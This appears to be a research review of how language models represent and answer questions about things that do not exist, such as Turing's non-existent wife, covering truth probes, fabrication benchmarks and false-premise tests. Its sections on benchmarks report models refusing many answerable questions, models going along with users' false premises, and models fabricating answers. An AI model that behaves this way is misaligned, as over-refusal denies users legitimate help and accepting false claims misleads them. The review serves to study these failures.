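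Recognising Turing's name might even make a model less likely to point out that he had no wife. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "can't answer" features are active both when the model lacks information and when it corrects a false premise in a question. If a familiar name suppresses these features, it may also suppress the correction. This is speculative, because the researchers did not test such a question, and the model may recall that Turing never married.

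Ferrando and colleagues also looked for latents that reflect uncertainty about the particular question. In an earlier Gemma chat model, they found one that predicted whether an answer would be right or wrong moderately well, with a score of 0.73. In ordinary text, it is active on passages about a fire whose cause is still under investigation, or a patient whose condition the police have not disclosed. In both cases the fact exists but is unknown. To recognise that Turing had no wife, a model would need a signal about whether he was married at all, such as whether the statement "Alan Turing was married" is true.

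## Internal signals for true, false and neither

Researchers need labeled statements to train a probe for whether a statement is true. "Turing had a wife" is easy to label as false, but "Turing's wife was a mathematician" is harder to label because there was no wife for it to describe correctly or incorrectly.

### Russell and Strawson

Russell and Strawson disagreed about such sentences, using the present King of France as their example. In *On Denoting*, Russell (1905) analysed "The present King of France is bald" as three claims: France has a king, it has only one, and he is bald. France was a republic, so the first claim is false, which makes the whole sentence false.

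In *On referring*, P. F. Strawson (1950) replied that a speaker who uses the phrase "the king of France" implies that there is a king but does not assert it. If there is no king, the speaker has said nothing true or false.

| Sentence | Russell | Strawson |
|---|---|---|
| Turing had a wife. | False | False |
| Turing's wife was a mathematician. | False | Neither |
| Turing's wife was not a mathematician. | False or true, depending on the reading | Neither |

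On Russell's view, the third sentence is false if it means "Turing had a wife who was not a mathematician" and true if it means "It is not the case that Turing had a wife who was a mathematician".

Russell thought the disagreement mattered little. TenSmeyer, in *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work*, quotes his reply that the use of the word "false" here is "purely a verbal question". In *Identifying reference and truth-values* (1964), Strawson narrowed his own claim, accepting that only some sentences about things that do not exist lack a truth value. *Presuppositional Account of Descriptions*, an overview on the philosophy site PhilPapers, gives "The King of France is sitting in that chair" as a sentence that seems simply false. One can look at the chair and see that he is not there. "Joan Clarke was Turing's wife" seems false for a similar reason, since one can check whom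 Clarke married.

Anyone training a probe has to decide how to label sentences about things that don't exist, such as "Turing's wife was a mathematician". Russell would count this sentence as false, along with ordinary errors such as "Turing was born in Paris", while Strawson would count it as neither true nor false, which requires a third label.

### A third category based on support

Most earlier probes for truth had only two labels. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2026), Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add a third, which they define by how strongly a model's knowledge *K* supports a statement φ and its negation ¬φ:

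- φ is true for the model if P(φ | *K*) ≥ ζ.
- φ is false for the model if P(¬φ | *K*) ≥ ξ.
- φ is neither if both probabilities are below their thresholds, ζ and ξ.

The table applies this definition to a model that has learned that Turing never married but has learned nothing about an obscure clerk. The probabilities are invented, and both thresholds are 0.8.

| Statement | Support for it | Support for its negation | Category |
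|---|---|---|---|
| Turing had a wife. | 0.02 | 0.98 | False |
| The clerk had a wife. | 0.60 | 0.40 | Neither |
| Turing's wife was a mathematician. | Below 0.01 | Above 0.99 or about 0.02 | False or neither |

The first two rows show why a three-way probe is promising. Given a statement that someone had a wife, the probe should register "false" if there was no wife and "neither" if the model doesn't know whether there was one.

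The last row is ambiguous because the negation has two readings. If it means that Turing had a wife who was not a mathematician, both the statement and its negation have almost no support, so the definition gives "neither". The clerk's case gets the same label because the model lacks information, although in Turing's case the model has all the information it needs. Strawson's "neither" applies only to Turing's case, where there is no wife, while the definition based on support gives "neither" for both.

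### Testing two-way probes on invented names

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad collected 22,655 statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of nouns. About half contain "not". The true and false statements, such as "The city of Mâcon is located in France", come from databases.

For the "neither" statements, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad needed claims that no model could have learned. They used a program that recorded which groups of letters tend to follow one another in real names and generated new names from these patterns. They then removed any that matched or nearly matched a real name in a database or a Google search, which left 219 of the 500 generated city names. A typical statement is "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", where neither the city nor the country exists.

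Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. One of the older two-way probes subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones, then classifies a statement as true or false by its position along the resulting direction. To extend such probes to the third category, the researchers counted a statement as "neither" if its score did not clearly fit one of the two labels.

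The two-way probes still labelled most statements about invented cities true or false, and the more common label depended on the model. In one set of results, a two-way probe labelled 66 per cent of them true and 17 per cent false in Llama-3-8B, but 4 per cent true and 79 per cent false in Gemma-7B. A researcher using such a probe could conclude that one model represented statements about the invented city of Staakess as true and another represented them as false, when neither had any information about the city.

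### The three-way probe

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call their own probe sAwMIL, for "sparse-aware multiple-instance learning". Older probes usually read only the last token of a statement. This one considers every token, on the assumption that only a few carry the signal. It uses a support vector machine, a classifier that places a flat boundary between two groups so as to leave the widest possible gap. To detect true statements, the training has three stages:

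1. The classifier treats each statement as a bag of tokens. It assumes that a true statement contains at least one token with the "true" signal, and that other statements contain none.
2. It scores every token in the true statements. Only high-scoring tokens in the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", keep the label "true". All other tokens become negative examples.
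3. A second classifier learns from these individual tokens and produces the final direction.

The same procedure gives a direction for false statements and another for "neither". A softmax then turns the three scores into probabilities. A separate set of labelled statements determines which labels the probe can rule out while keeping the right one at least 90 per cent of the time on average. If no label remains, or more than one does, the probe abstains.

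The table gives the probe's average score with abstention turned off, so every test statement counts. A score of 1 means perfect classification and 0 means no better than chance.

| Training statements | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Medicines | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The two-way probe based on averages, when applied to the last token, scored 0.60 to 0.80 on cities, 0.48 to 0.60 on medicines and about 0.4 on words, even though it was trained and tested on statements from the same topic. The three-way probe is clearly better at this task. It also works on topics it was not trained on, although its lower scores after training on cities suggest that part of what it learned from them was specific to places.

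The models' answers were much less accurate than the probe. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was given a multiple-choice question about each statement, it classified at least 95 per cent of the true and false statements about cities correctly. But it chose "neither" for only 27 per cent of the statements about invented cities and called 65 per cent of them false. The probe scored 0.97 on the same model and topic. This comparison favours the probe, which had thousands of labelled examples, while the model had only an instruction. Still, the activations contained information that the answers mostly did not reflect.

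### Are true and false opposites?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites in any dataset. The cosine between them was always above −1, the value one might expect if a model stored truth on a single axis. They also computed the effective rank of the two directions, which is close to 1 if they lie along one line and 2 if they are fully independent. For their probe it was 1.93. They conclude that models do not store truth and falsehood symmetrically.

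This does not follow from the angle alone, because each direction also has to separate its own category from the invented statements. A hypothetical model might store just two numbers for each statement. The first is 1 for true, −1 for false and 0 for invented, so true and false are exact opposites. The second is 1 for familiar names and 0 for unfamiliar ones.

| Statement | Truth | Familiarity | Direction that best separates it from the other two |
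|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| False | −1 | 1 | (−1, 1) |
| Invented | 0 | 0 | (0, −1) |

The directions for "true" and "false" are perpendicular here, with a cosine of 0 and an effective rank of 2. The reported result is therefore compatible with one axis for truth and a separate signal for familiarity, like the one researchers have found for names.

The third signal could also reflect only the model's unfamiliarity with the invented names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did not compare it with the known features for unfamiliar names. The spelling of the invented names may also help the probe, since a generated word such as "Marbate" can look slightly unlike a real country's name even when its letter patterns are common.

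### Steering with the "true" direction

To find out whether the directions affect what a model writes, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave it an incomplete statement, such as "The city of Riga is in". They added a direction to the activations at the last token, or subtracted it, and measured how the log-probability of the right ending, "Latvia", changed. They did the same for random tokens of the same length. The effect is

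(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ for the right ending) − (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ for the random tokens),

where Δ⁺ is the change after adding the direction and Δ⁻ the change after subtracting it. This removes any shift that affects all tokens equally. With 16 models and three datasets, there were 48 tests for each probe.

| Direction, at the stronger of two settings | Tests with a significant effect | Standardised size of effect |
|---|---|---|
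| Two-way, difference of averages | 24 of 48 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary support vector machine, "true" | 34 of 48 | 0.33 |
| Two-way, with a separate axis for negation | 40 of 48 | 0.41 |
| sAwMIL, "true" | 41 of 48 | 0.44 |

The "true" direction influences the output in most models, but the test is fairly lenient. It counted any significant increase or decrease, so a case where adding "true" made the right ending less likely would also have passed. Comparing the right ending with random tokens also made the test easier to pass. A direction that made every country more likely, regardless of truth, would raise "Latvia" relative to random tokens. Comparing "Latvia" with "Estonia" would have ruled this out.

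The larger gap for absent values is that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered only with the "true" direction. Nobody has shown that the "neither" direction changes a model's answers.

### Fictional places and invented ones

Staakess does not exist, and no model has read about it, so a probe that separates it from Riga could be detecting either its nonexistence or the model's unfamiliarity with it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented names only stand in for missing knowledge, and that someone still needs to check whether models represent real facts they don't know in the same way. Two other kinds of subject would help to separate the two explanations.

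| | The model has read about it | The model has not read about it |
|---|---|---|
| It exists | Riga | A real village missing from the training data |
| It does not exist | Bikini Bottom | Staakess |

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2026) added the lower left cell in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. Bikini Bottom is the cartoon character SpongeBob's underwater home, so it probably appears often in models' training data. The study used statements about fictional cities, diseases, medicines and words, and about invented names, some spelled like real names and others like fictional ones.

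The study asked 21 open models whether each of several true statements was true, false or neither. It then asked again with 100 statements of one kind at the start of the prompt, and counted how many of the true statements each model stopped accepting. For example, a model might stop accepting that Surat is in India after reading 100 claims like "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The table gives the median share of true statements that models stopped accepting.

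| Statements at the start of the prompt | Cities | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, spelled like real names | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, spelled like fictional names | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, and true within the story | 17% | 29% |

None of the things in these added statements exist, but for cities, the unfamiliar ones disturbed the models' judgements about twice as much as the familiar ones. The pattern was weaker for medicines. Familiarity therefore seems to matter separately from existence, so it would be a mistake to treat all statements about non-existent things as one category. Familiarity may not fully explain the difference, though. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" mentions a real ocean, while both names in the Norminsk example are made up. A page of meaningless names might also lead a model to treat the task as a puzzle.

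Dies and colleagues also retrained the sAwMIL probe with one kind of untrue statement labelled "true". This moved under 2 per cent of the actually true statements about cities to the other side of the boundary, under 4 per cent of those about medicines and under 8 per cent of those about words. A probe can therefore learn any of these groupings from the activations, but because the researchers chose the labels, the results don't show which grouping the model itself uses.

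Neither test measured whether a probe can distinguish Bikini Bottom from Staakess, and neither included real things that a model has not learned about, the upper right cell of the table. Turing's wife does not fit anywhere in the table, because Turing is real and familiar to the model and only the wife does not exist.

### A third truth value with no missing information

*Neither True nor False* (Nakshbandi, An and colleagues, 2026) studies sentences closer to Strawson's idea. Suppose five patients took a drug and three improved. Neither "The patients improved" nor "The patients didn't improve" is true, because three improved and two did not. Adults often judge both sentences to be neither completely true nor completely false, even though every relevant fact is available. Some linguists explain this by saying that both sentences presuppose that either all the patients improved or none did.

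The researchers wrote 100 scenarios of this kind and asked seven open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to label each sentence "True", "False" or "Neither". On average, the models answered "Neither" to both the sentence and its negation in only 5 per cent of scenarios. The best model, Gemma 2, did so in 15 per cent, and Mistral never did.

The 5 per cent figure slightly understates the models' accuracy, because it counts only cases where both answers were right. The models answered "Neither" for the positive sentence in 40 per cent of cases and for the negated sentence in 8 per cent. They labelled the negated sentence false in 84 per cent of cases. They almost never made mistakes with "All the patients improved" or "Not all the patients improved", so the errors did not come from misreading the numbers.

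When Nakshbandi and colleagues asked for reasoning, models that called the positive sentence false had nearly always reworded it with "all". Mistral, for example, took "The dogs barked" to mean that all the dogs barked, and rejected it because some had not. The models had identified what would make the sentence true and then treated anything less as false. Explaining the rule raised one model's share of scenarios with two right answers from 1 to 56 per cent, but Llama-3.1 responded by calling both sentences false in 99 per cent of scenarios.

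These models resemble Russell in one respect, since he also counted a sentence with a failed presupposition as false. If a model labels "Turing's wife was a mathematician" false, it may represent that Turing had no wife, or that his wife had a different job. The negated sentence, "Turing's wife was not a mathematician", provides more evidence, because a model that represents a wife with a different job should label it true. Labeling both sentences false would be consistent with representing that Turing had no wife, but the plural sentences show that some models label both members of a pair false for other reasons.

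Nakshbandi and colleagues examined only the models' answers, so the activations might still contain a signal for the third truth value. In one model, activations distinguished invented cities from real ones even though the model usually called statements about both true or false.

### An experiment with real people

No experiment described so far compares values that do not exist with values that exist but that the model does not know, using real subjects for both. Such an experiment could use four groups of men.

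| Group | Expected signal for "He had a wife" | Right reply to "Who was his wife?" |
|---|---|---|
| Married, and the model can name the wife | True | Her name |
| Married, and the model knows this but cannot name the wife | True | I don't know her name |
| Married, but the model does not know whether he was | Neither | I don't know whether he had one |
| Never married, and the model knows this | False | He had none |

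The second group corresponds to Wikidata's *somevalue*, the third to a missing entry, and the fourth to *novalue*. If a probe separated the fourth group from both the second and the third, that would be strong evidence that a model represents absence.

The groups are hard to match. Biographers are more likely to record that a man never married if he was famous, while men whose wives a model cannot name will mostly be obscure. Without careful matching, a probe could succeed by detecting fame. The fourth group therefore needs some obscure bachelors, and all the groups should be similar in how well the model knows the men, when they lived and what they did. Monks would be a poor choice because their occupation implies the answer. Wikidata's no-value statements could supply candidates, but researchers would have to check them against biographies, since editors sometimes confuse *novalue* with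 *somevalue*.

Researchers would also have to establish what information each model has, for example by asking "Did he ever marry?" several times in different words. If they trained the probe on the same questions, however, it might only detect that the model was about to write "no". It would be better to read the activations after "Who was his wife?", including in cases where the model goes on to invent a name. If the probe still detected absence in those cases, the model would have a representation of "there is none" that did not affect its answer. If the probe worked only when the model was about to answer that he never married, it might be reading the planned reply.

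A probe trained on questions about wives should then be tested on questions about children, parent companies and land borders. If it worked only for wives, it would probably have learned to detect unmarried men rather than absence in general. Finally, steering could test whether the signal affects the model's answers. Adding the direction for absence should change the answer from an invented name to "He never married". More replies of "I don't know" would not count as success.

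## What models say when asked about things that do not exist

An experiment with real people, such as the one with four groups of men, needs a documented answer for every person. Invented things are much easier to work with because any description a model gives of an invented disease, for example, is wrong. Researchers don't have to look up the right answer, and they can write as many questions as they like. Most tests of what models say therefore use non-existent subjects, and few use absent values, such as the spouse of someone who never married.

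### How PhantomBench invents its names

PhantomBench, the test by Jung and Gonen, contains 62,411 names of things that do not exist. Of these, 36,901 are technical terms, such as "levamisole dermatitis", and 25,510 are names of events, creative works and places, such as "Dock Hill miners' strike".

The made-up terms are built from lists of real medical, scientific and legal terms. A program split words in two, keeping common beginnings and endings whole, and joined halves of different words, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" became "entermolecule". It then replaced half the words in a real term, either with these blends or with words from other terms. To name an event, it combined a common pattern, such as "Battle for", with a rarer word from the same category, such as "Wagner".

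This produced 109,573 candidates. Jung and Gonen searched for each one in Dolma, a 2.6-trillion-token collection of web pages, books, academic papers and computer code. They tried four ways of capitalising each name and discarded the 31,001 names that Dolma contained. They also removed some of the event names so that no single pattern dominated.

Two fluent English speakers rated a sample of the invented names alongside rare real ones. They found the two kinds about equally convincing, but rated the invented event names as less specific than the real ones. For example, "Delta Air train crash" reads more like a description than a name.

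### Asking whether a thing exists and asking what it is

Models in the test answer questions about whether each thing exists, what it is or means, and when and where it happened or began. Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies each reply as abstaining or not, and every reply that doesn't abstain counts as a fabrication. For the question about existence, a fabrication is usually a false "yes".

Six of the 23 models tested, all open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered questions about every name. The table gives the percentage of their replies that were fabrications.

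| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.8 |
| Average | 16.2 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 28.7 |

On average, the models fabricated twice as often when asked what a thing was as when asked whether it existed. Gemma 3 raises both averages a lot, and without it they would be about 23 and 10 per cent respectively. But all six models fabricated more often when asked what a thing was.

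The table also shows that models often explain things they would not call real if asked directly. Gemma 3 explained 86.7 per cent of the names but called only 46.5 per cent of them real. For at least 40 per cent of the names, therefore, it gave an explanation but did not confirm that the thing existed.

Jung and Gonen conclude that models are more likely to make something up when the question presupposes that the thing exists, but this can't be the whole explanation. "When did X originate?" and "What does X mean?" both presuppose that X exists, yet Llama 3.1 made up a date for only 1.4 per cent of the names, less often than it said that a name was real. Jung and Gonen suggest that a date or a place has to meet stricter requirements, while many different texts could pass as a meaning.

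The parts of a name can also suggest a meaning. Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is an inflammation of the skin, so a reader can work out what "levamisole dermatitis" would mean if doctors used the phrase. A model that explains it this way without any warning counts as fabricating, even though the explanation may be sensible. Models fabricated more often when names looked more natural, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.2.

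The other models answered questions about smaller samples. The newest, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, had the following results on 1,060 terms and 1,200 names of events, works and places.

| Question | Terms: fabrications | Events, works and places: fabrications |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 6.3% | 9.0% |
| What is it? | 41.6% | 30.8% |
| When? | 14.1% | 14.3% |
| Where? | 27.1% | 27.7% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash was good at recognising invented names when asked directly, but still explained about four in ten invented terms. It did worse than its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, on seven of these eight measures. The exception was the question of whether a term exists, on which the two models differed by about half a percentage point.

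### Size, reasoning and specialist training

Larger models sometimes fabricated more than smaller ones. In the Qwen 3 family, fabrication mostly fell as the models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose again at 32 billion. When asked where invented events took place, the 14-billion model fabricated 16 per cent of the time and the 32-billion model 43 per cent. Llama's fabrication rate for the meanings of terms rose from 26 per cent with 8 billion parameters to 51 per cent with 70 billion.

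The small Llama model is version 3.1 and the large one is version 3.3, so they differ in more than size. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested both versions at 70 billion parameters. Part of the benchmark asks about animals, plants, bacteria and medicines whose names combine words from real ones, and about shops, events and products that language models invented. At that size, Llama 3.1 treated these things as real 24 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 did so 41 per cent of the time. The largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, did so 7 per cent of the time. The increase that Jung and Gonen found in Llama may therefore come largely from how Meta trained the later version.

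The recombined names fooled all 13 models in Bang and colleagues' study more often than the invented shops, events and products did. For GPT-4o, the rates were 66 and 19 per cent respectively. One reason may be that a scientific name suggests a description. *Lusitanica* means "Portuguese", so a model asked about the invented animal *Penapis lusitanica* can plausibly answer that it lives in Portugal.

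The evidence on reasoning is mixed. GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, rarely said that an invented term was real. But when asked for a place, it gave one for 73 per cent of the terms at its low reasoning setting and 44 per cent at its medium setting. The lower figure may not reflect an improvement, because at the medium setting the model finished only a quarter of its replies to that question before it ran out of space, and Jung and Gonen scored only the finished ones.

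Kirichenko and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison in AbstentionBench, which combines 20 sets of questions, including maths problems with missing information and questions with false premises. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models each was built from. The reasoning models abstained an average of 24 per cent less often on questions they should not have answered. They often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the effect may have changed.

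On AbstentionBench, models did well on questions whose answers nobody knows but struggled with questions with false premises. It may therefore be easier for a model to say that nobody knows the answer than to point out that a question has no answer. The comparison is rough, because the questions come from different datasets and may differ in difficulty.

Training on specialist texts had no consistent effect on how often models in PhantomBench fabricated answers. MedGemma, Google's medical model, fabricated answers to 47 per cent of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90 per cent for the general model of the same size. But for BioMistral, a medical version of Mistral, the rate was 76 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the original. A legal version of Mistral fabricated answers to 90 per cent of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64 per cent for the original.

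### What the PhantomBench score can show

PhantomBench treats names missing from Dolma as non-existent, which is a closed-world assumption. This is safer for technical terms than for events. A technical term exists only if people use it, so its absence from such a large collection is close to proof that it doesn't exist. But an event such as a miners' strike can happen without anyone writing about it online.

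Jung and Gonen checked the assumption in two ways on a sample of 2,260 names. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with access to Google Search, marked 104 of them as existing. They also found that 156 had a variant in Dolma, such as "vibration coefficients" for "vibratory coefficients". Leaving out either group barely changed the fabrication rates, so the assumption probably causes few errors here.

The larger problem is that the main score treats "I don't know this term" and "There is no such term" alike. In a follow-up analysis, Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions into five types:

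- The model expresses uncertainty or a lack of knowledge.
- It suggests that the user meant something else.
- It asks for more context.
- It guesses at a meaning from the parts of the name.
- It does not give the requested detail, but assumes that the thing exists.

There is no separate response type for plain denials, so the results show how often models avoided describing an invented thing, but not how often they said it did not exist.

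A model can also get a good score by refusing most questions. In Bang and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 13 per cent of the invented things as real, but it refused 83 per cent of short questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. GPT-4o refused only 4 per cent of those questions but accepted 42 per cent of the invented things. The three models with the lowest fabrication rates in PhantomBench also abstained relatively often when asked about well-known real things.

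To compare invented names with real ones, Jung and Gonen collected real names that were either rare (at most 15 occurrences in Dolma) or common (at least 500). They calculated abstention rates for 64 combinations of model, question and kind of name. The rates for invented names correlated at 0.78 with those for rare real names, but at only 0.31 with those for common ones. The mix of the five types of abstention was also very similar for invented and rare names.

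Jung and Gonen present this as an advantage, because invented names can stand in for rare real ones, which are hard to collect and check in large numbers. But the result suggests that the models respond mostly to how unfamiliar a name is, as the experiments on internal signals also found. If so, an abstention is weak evidence that the thing does not exist.

The fifth type of abstention was more frequent for common names. For example, a model might reply that a concept was not released on any particular date. Such replies are the closest PhantomBench comes to cases where a value is absent or a property cannot apply. But this type also includes replies in which the model could not work out the detail, and the analysis does not check whether the model was right to withhold it.

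Even when a model abstains, its reply can contain fabrications. Jung and Gonen read 64 such replies and found specific claims about related things in 23, of which 11 included something false or non-existent. That is 17 per cent of the replies, a rough estimate given the small sample. When asked about the "Delta Air train crash", Mistral replied that it was not a widely known incident, then described a collision at Los Angeles airport that never happened. The main score would count all 64 replies as successes.

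### A test with "none" and "I don't know" as separate options

MetaMedQA, the multiple-choice test used in *Jev in Medicine*, comes closer to the distinction because it makes a model choose between "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". The correct choice is "None of the above" for 115 of its 1,373 questions and "I don't know or cannot answer" for another 162. Of those 162, 100 are about a fictional organ, and others are malformed, such as those that refer to a missing picture.

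Jev assigns a probability to each option instead of writing text, so it cannot make up an answer that isn't on the list, although it can choose one that makes no sense. The study compared it with GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model that can answer with or without reasoning first. The table shows what the models chose for the 100 questions about the fictional organ.

| Model | A medical answer | None of the above | I don't know |
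|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 52 | 38 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Sol with reasoning | 63 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Sol without reasoning | 40 | 56 | 4 |

The answer key counts only "I don't know" as correct. By that standard, GPT-6 Sol did better with reasoning, giving 9 correct answers compared with 4 without it. If either of the last two options counted as an abstention, the model would do much worse with reasoning, with 37 abstentions compared with 60 without it. The second measure seems more useful because the serious error is giving a medical answer about an organ that does not exist.

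The answer key is debatable. A student who was certain that the organ did not exist could reasonably choose "None of the above", because nothing on the list would be true of it, and would get no credit. "I don't know" better suits a student who had never heard of the organ and thought it might be real. The test therefore gives credit for admitting ignorance when the ideal answer is to deny that the organ exists.

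It is also unclear whether GPT-6 Sol chose "None of the above" because it recognised that the organ was fictional or only because it found the other options unconvincing. With reasoning, it also chose "None of the above" for 74 per cent of the 115 questions where that was the correct answer, none of which were about the fictional organ.

General caution does not explain these choices, because with reasoning GPT-6 Sol chose "None of the above" or "I don't know" for only 25 of the 1,096 questions that had a correct medical answer on the list. It may instead have treated every exam question as having an answer, since it had no warning that some might not. In an earlier study by Griot and colleagues, GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for 3.7 per cent of the questions where that was correct when it had no warning, and for 44 to 52 per cent when the prompt warned that some questions might be unanswerable.

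### Absent values of real subjects

A model's results on unfamiliar, invented names may not predict what it says about the wife of a familiar man such as Turing.

Researchers rarely ask models about facts that do not exist, partly because of how they select questions. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) includes questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, but requires each question to have a single answer that is easy to check. This excludes questions about the spouse of someone who never married.

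The closest evidence comes from questions that presuppose something false about a real subject. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) tested three models on the positions that four German parties had stated for the 2024 European elections. They asked directly whether a party held a position, and they also asked loaded questions, such as whether voters had discovered that the centre-right CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a national currency, a position it did not hold.

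GPT-4o answered 76.5 per cent of the direct questions correctly. On loaded questions, it rejected the false claim in only 38.1 per cent of its replies, accepted it in 41.4 per cent, and was unclear in the rest. Only some of these errors came from a lack of knowledge. Even when the loaded questions were about facts it had got right in all six direct replies, GPT-4o rejected the false claim in all three attempts for only 53 per cent of them.

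Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that the model imitates people's reluctance to contradict each other. GPT-4o's results on the direct questions support this. It was right 89.5 per cent of the time when the answer was "yes" and 63.6 per cent when it was "no".

A model could fail on Turing in the same way, by correctly answering that he never married and then naming a wife when asked who his wife was. The study does not show this directly, because each party did have a position, and only the description of it in the question was wrong. The annotators counted "I don't know" as a rejection of the false claim, so GPT-4o corrected the user in at most 38.1 per cent of replies.

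*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) separates the reasons for refusing. Models received a question with one or more passages of text and had to return either an answer or a code for why the question could not be answered. One code is for missing information, as when the text does not name a company's chief executive. Another is for a false premise, as when the question is about a company's Mars division but the text indicates that it has none. The company is real in both examples, so the first code corresponds to an unknown value and the second to an absent one.

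Claude 4 Sonnet, the best model on single passages, refused for the right reason in 73.0 per cent of the cases where it should have refused. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1 per cent. GPT-4o almost always detected that something was wrong, but it gave the right reason only 54.1 per cent of the time and refused more than 60 per cent of the questions it could have answered. Across the board, models tended to give "missing information" as the reason when the problem was something else, especially when a question was ambiguous or asked for more detail than the text gave.

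Recognising that a question has no reliable answer is therefore a partly separate skill from recognising why. But these tests measure how well models read a supplied text, so they do not show whether a model relying on memory would distinguish a value that does not exist from one that is unknown.

### Checking the question before answering it

One remedy for loaded questions is to have the model list a question's presuppositions and check each one before answering. For "Who was Turing's wife?", it would list "Turing had a wife", find that this is false, and reply that he never married.

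Wang and colleagues tested several versions of this method, along with other methods, on four sets of questions. They scored replies from 1 to 5. A reply to a question with a false presupposition scored 5 if it clearly corrected the mistake, and a reply to an ordinary question scored 5 if it made no needless correction. In almost all settings, methods that did better on questions with false presuppositions did worse on ordinary questions.

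To estimate the effect on real users, they weighted the scores by their estimate that 13 per cent of questions have a false presupposition:

overall score = 0.13 × *F* + 0.87 × *T*,

where *F* is the average score on questions with a false presupposition and *T* is the average on ordinary ones. On this measure, simply answering the question was the best method. The weights make it hard for any check to pay off, since a gain of one point on *F* adds 0.13 to the overall score and a loss of only 0.15 points on *T* cancels it.

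Fact-checking is the weak step. With web search, Gemini-3-Flash rejected 281 of 300 false presuppositions built from Wikidata, but it also rejected 71 of 300 true ones. At these rates, if each question had one presupposition to check and 13 per cent of these were false, about 63 per cent of the model's objections would be to true presuppositions.

More evidence and more reasoning did not reliably help. Gemini-3-Flash accepted 38 of the 116 true presuppositions about cancer, but only 36 with web search and 25 with reasoning and no documents. Smaller models often improved with four relevant passages, but tended to get worse again with every available passage.

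The overall score also gives a needless correction the same weight as an uncorrected falsehood. That may be right for casual questions, but a hospital might consider it much worse for a chatbot to go along with a patient's false belief about a treatment. If the hospital counted that error as seven times as bad, the two kinds of question would have roughly equal weight, and a method that often makes needless corrections could still be worth using.

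A better check would have three possible results: the evidence supports the presupposition, contradicts it, or does not settle it. A biography saying that Turing never married contradicts "Turing had a wife", so the model can deny it. A search for an obscure clerk may find nothing about a marriage, and the model should then reply that it doesn't know whether he had a wife. If the model rejected whatever it could not confirm, it would tell a family historian that the clerk never married.

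## Deciding from a record whether a missing entry means no

Suppose a family historian gives a chatbot a parish marriage register and asks whether an obscure clerk ever married. His name is not in it. The chatbot doesn't have to remember anything about the clerk, but it still has to choose between "he never married" and "I don't know". The right choice depends on which marriages the register covers.

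### When a missing entry justifies "no"

A missing entry justifies "no" if the record meets three conditions:

- It does not contain the fact.
- It is complete for whatever it covers.
- It covers everything the question is about.

Even a complete register of marriages in one parish from 1800 to 1850 fails the last condition, because the clerk could have married elsewhere or in 1851. (If a source states outright that he never married, the historian does not need any of these conditions.)

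In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) write *S*(*q*) for the scope of a question and *S*(*E*) for the scope of the evidence. If the evidence does not contain the fact, the answer is "no" only when the evidence is complete for *S*(*E*) and

*S*(*q*) ⊆ *S*(*E*),

which means that the question's scope lies entirely inside the evidence's scope. In every other case the answer is "unknown".

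Their example question is whether any paper in any track of MLConf 2024, a fictional conference, had a title containing "calibrated retrieval". The reader sees a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. The titles are the same in all three rows of the table.

| Source of the titles | Complete? | Covers all tracks? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 results of a keyword search | No | Yes | Unknown |
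| Official index of the whole conference | Yes | Yes | No |
| Official index of the main track | Yes | No | Unknown |

The paper could be the twenty-first search result, or it could belong to a track that the main index omits. Someone who looked only at the titles would give the same answer each time and be wrong at least once.

Database researchers define completeness similarly. *Complete Approximations of Incomplete Queries* (2024) compares the database someone has, *D*ᵃ, with an ideal one that contains every true fact, *D*ⁱ. A query *Q* is complete if it returns the same answer on both, so that *Q*(*D*ⁱ) = *Q*(*D*ᵃ). Nobody has the ideal database, so in practice people rely on completeness statements, such as a statement that the database includes all pupils at primary schools in the district of Merano. That is enough for questions about those pupils, even if the database lacks some language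 learners.

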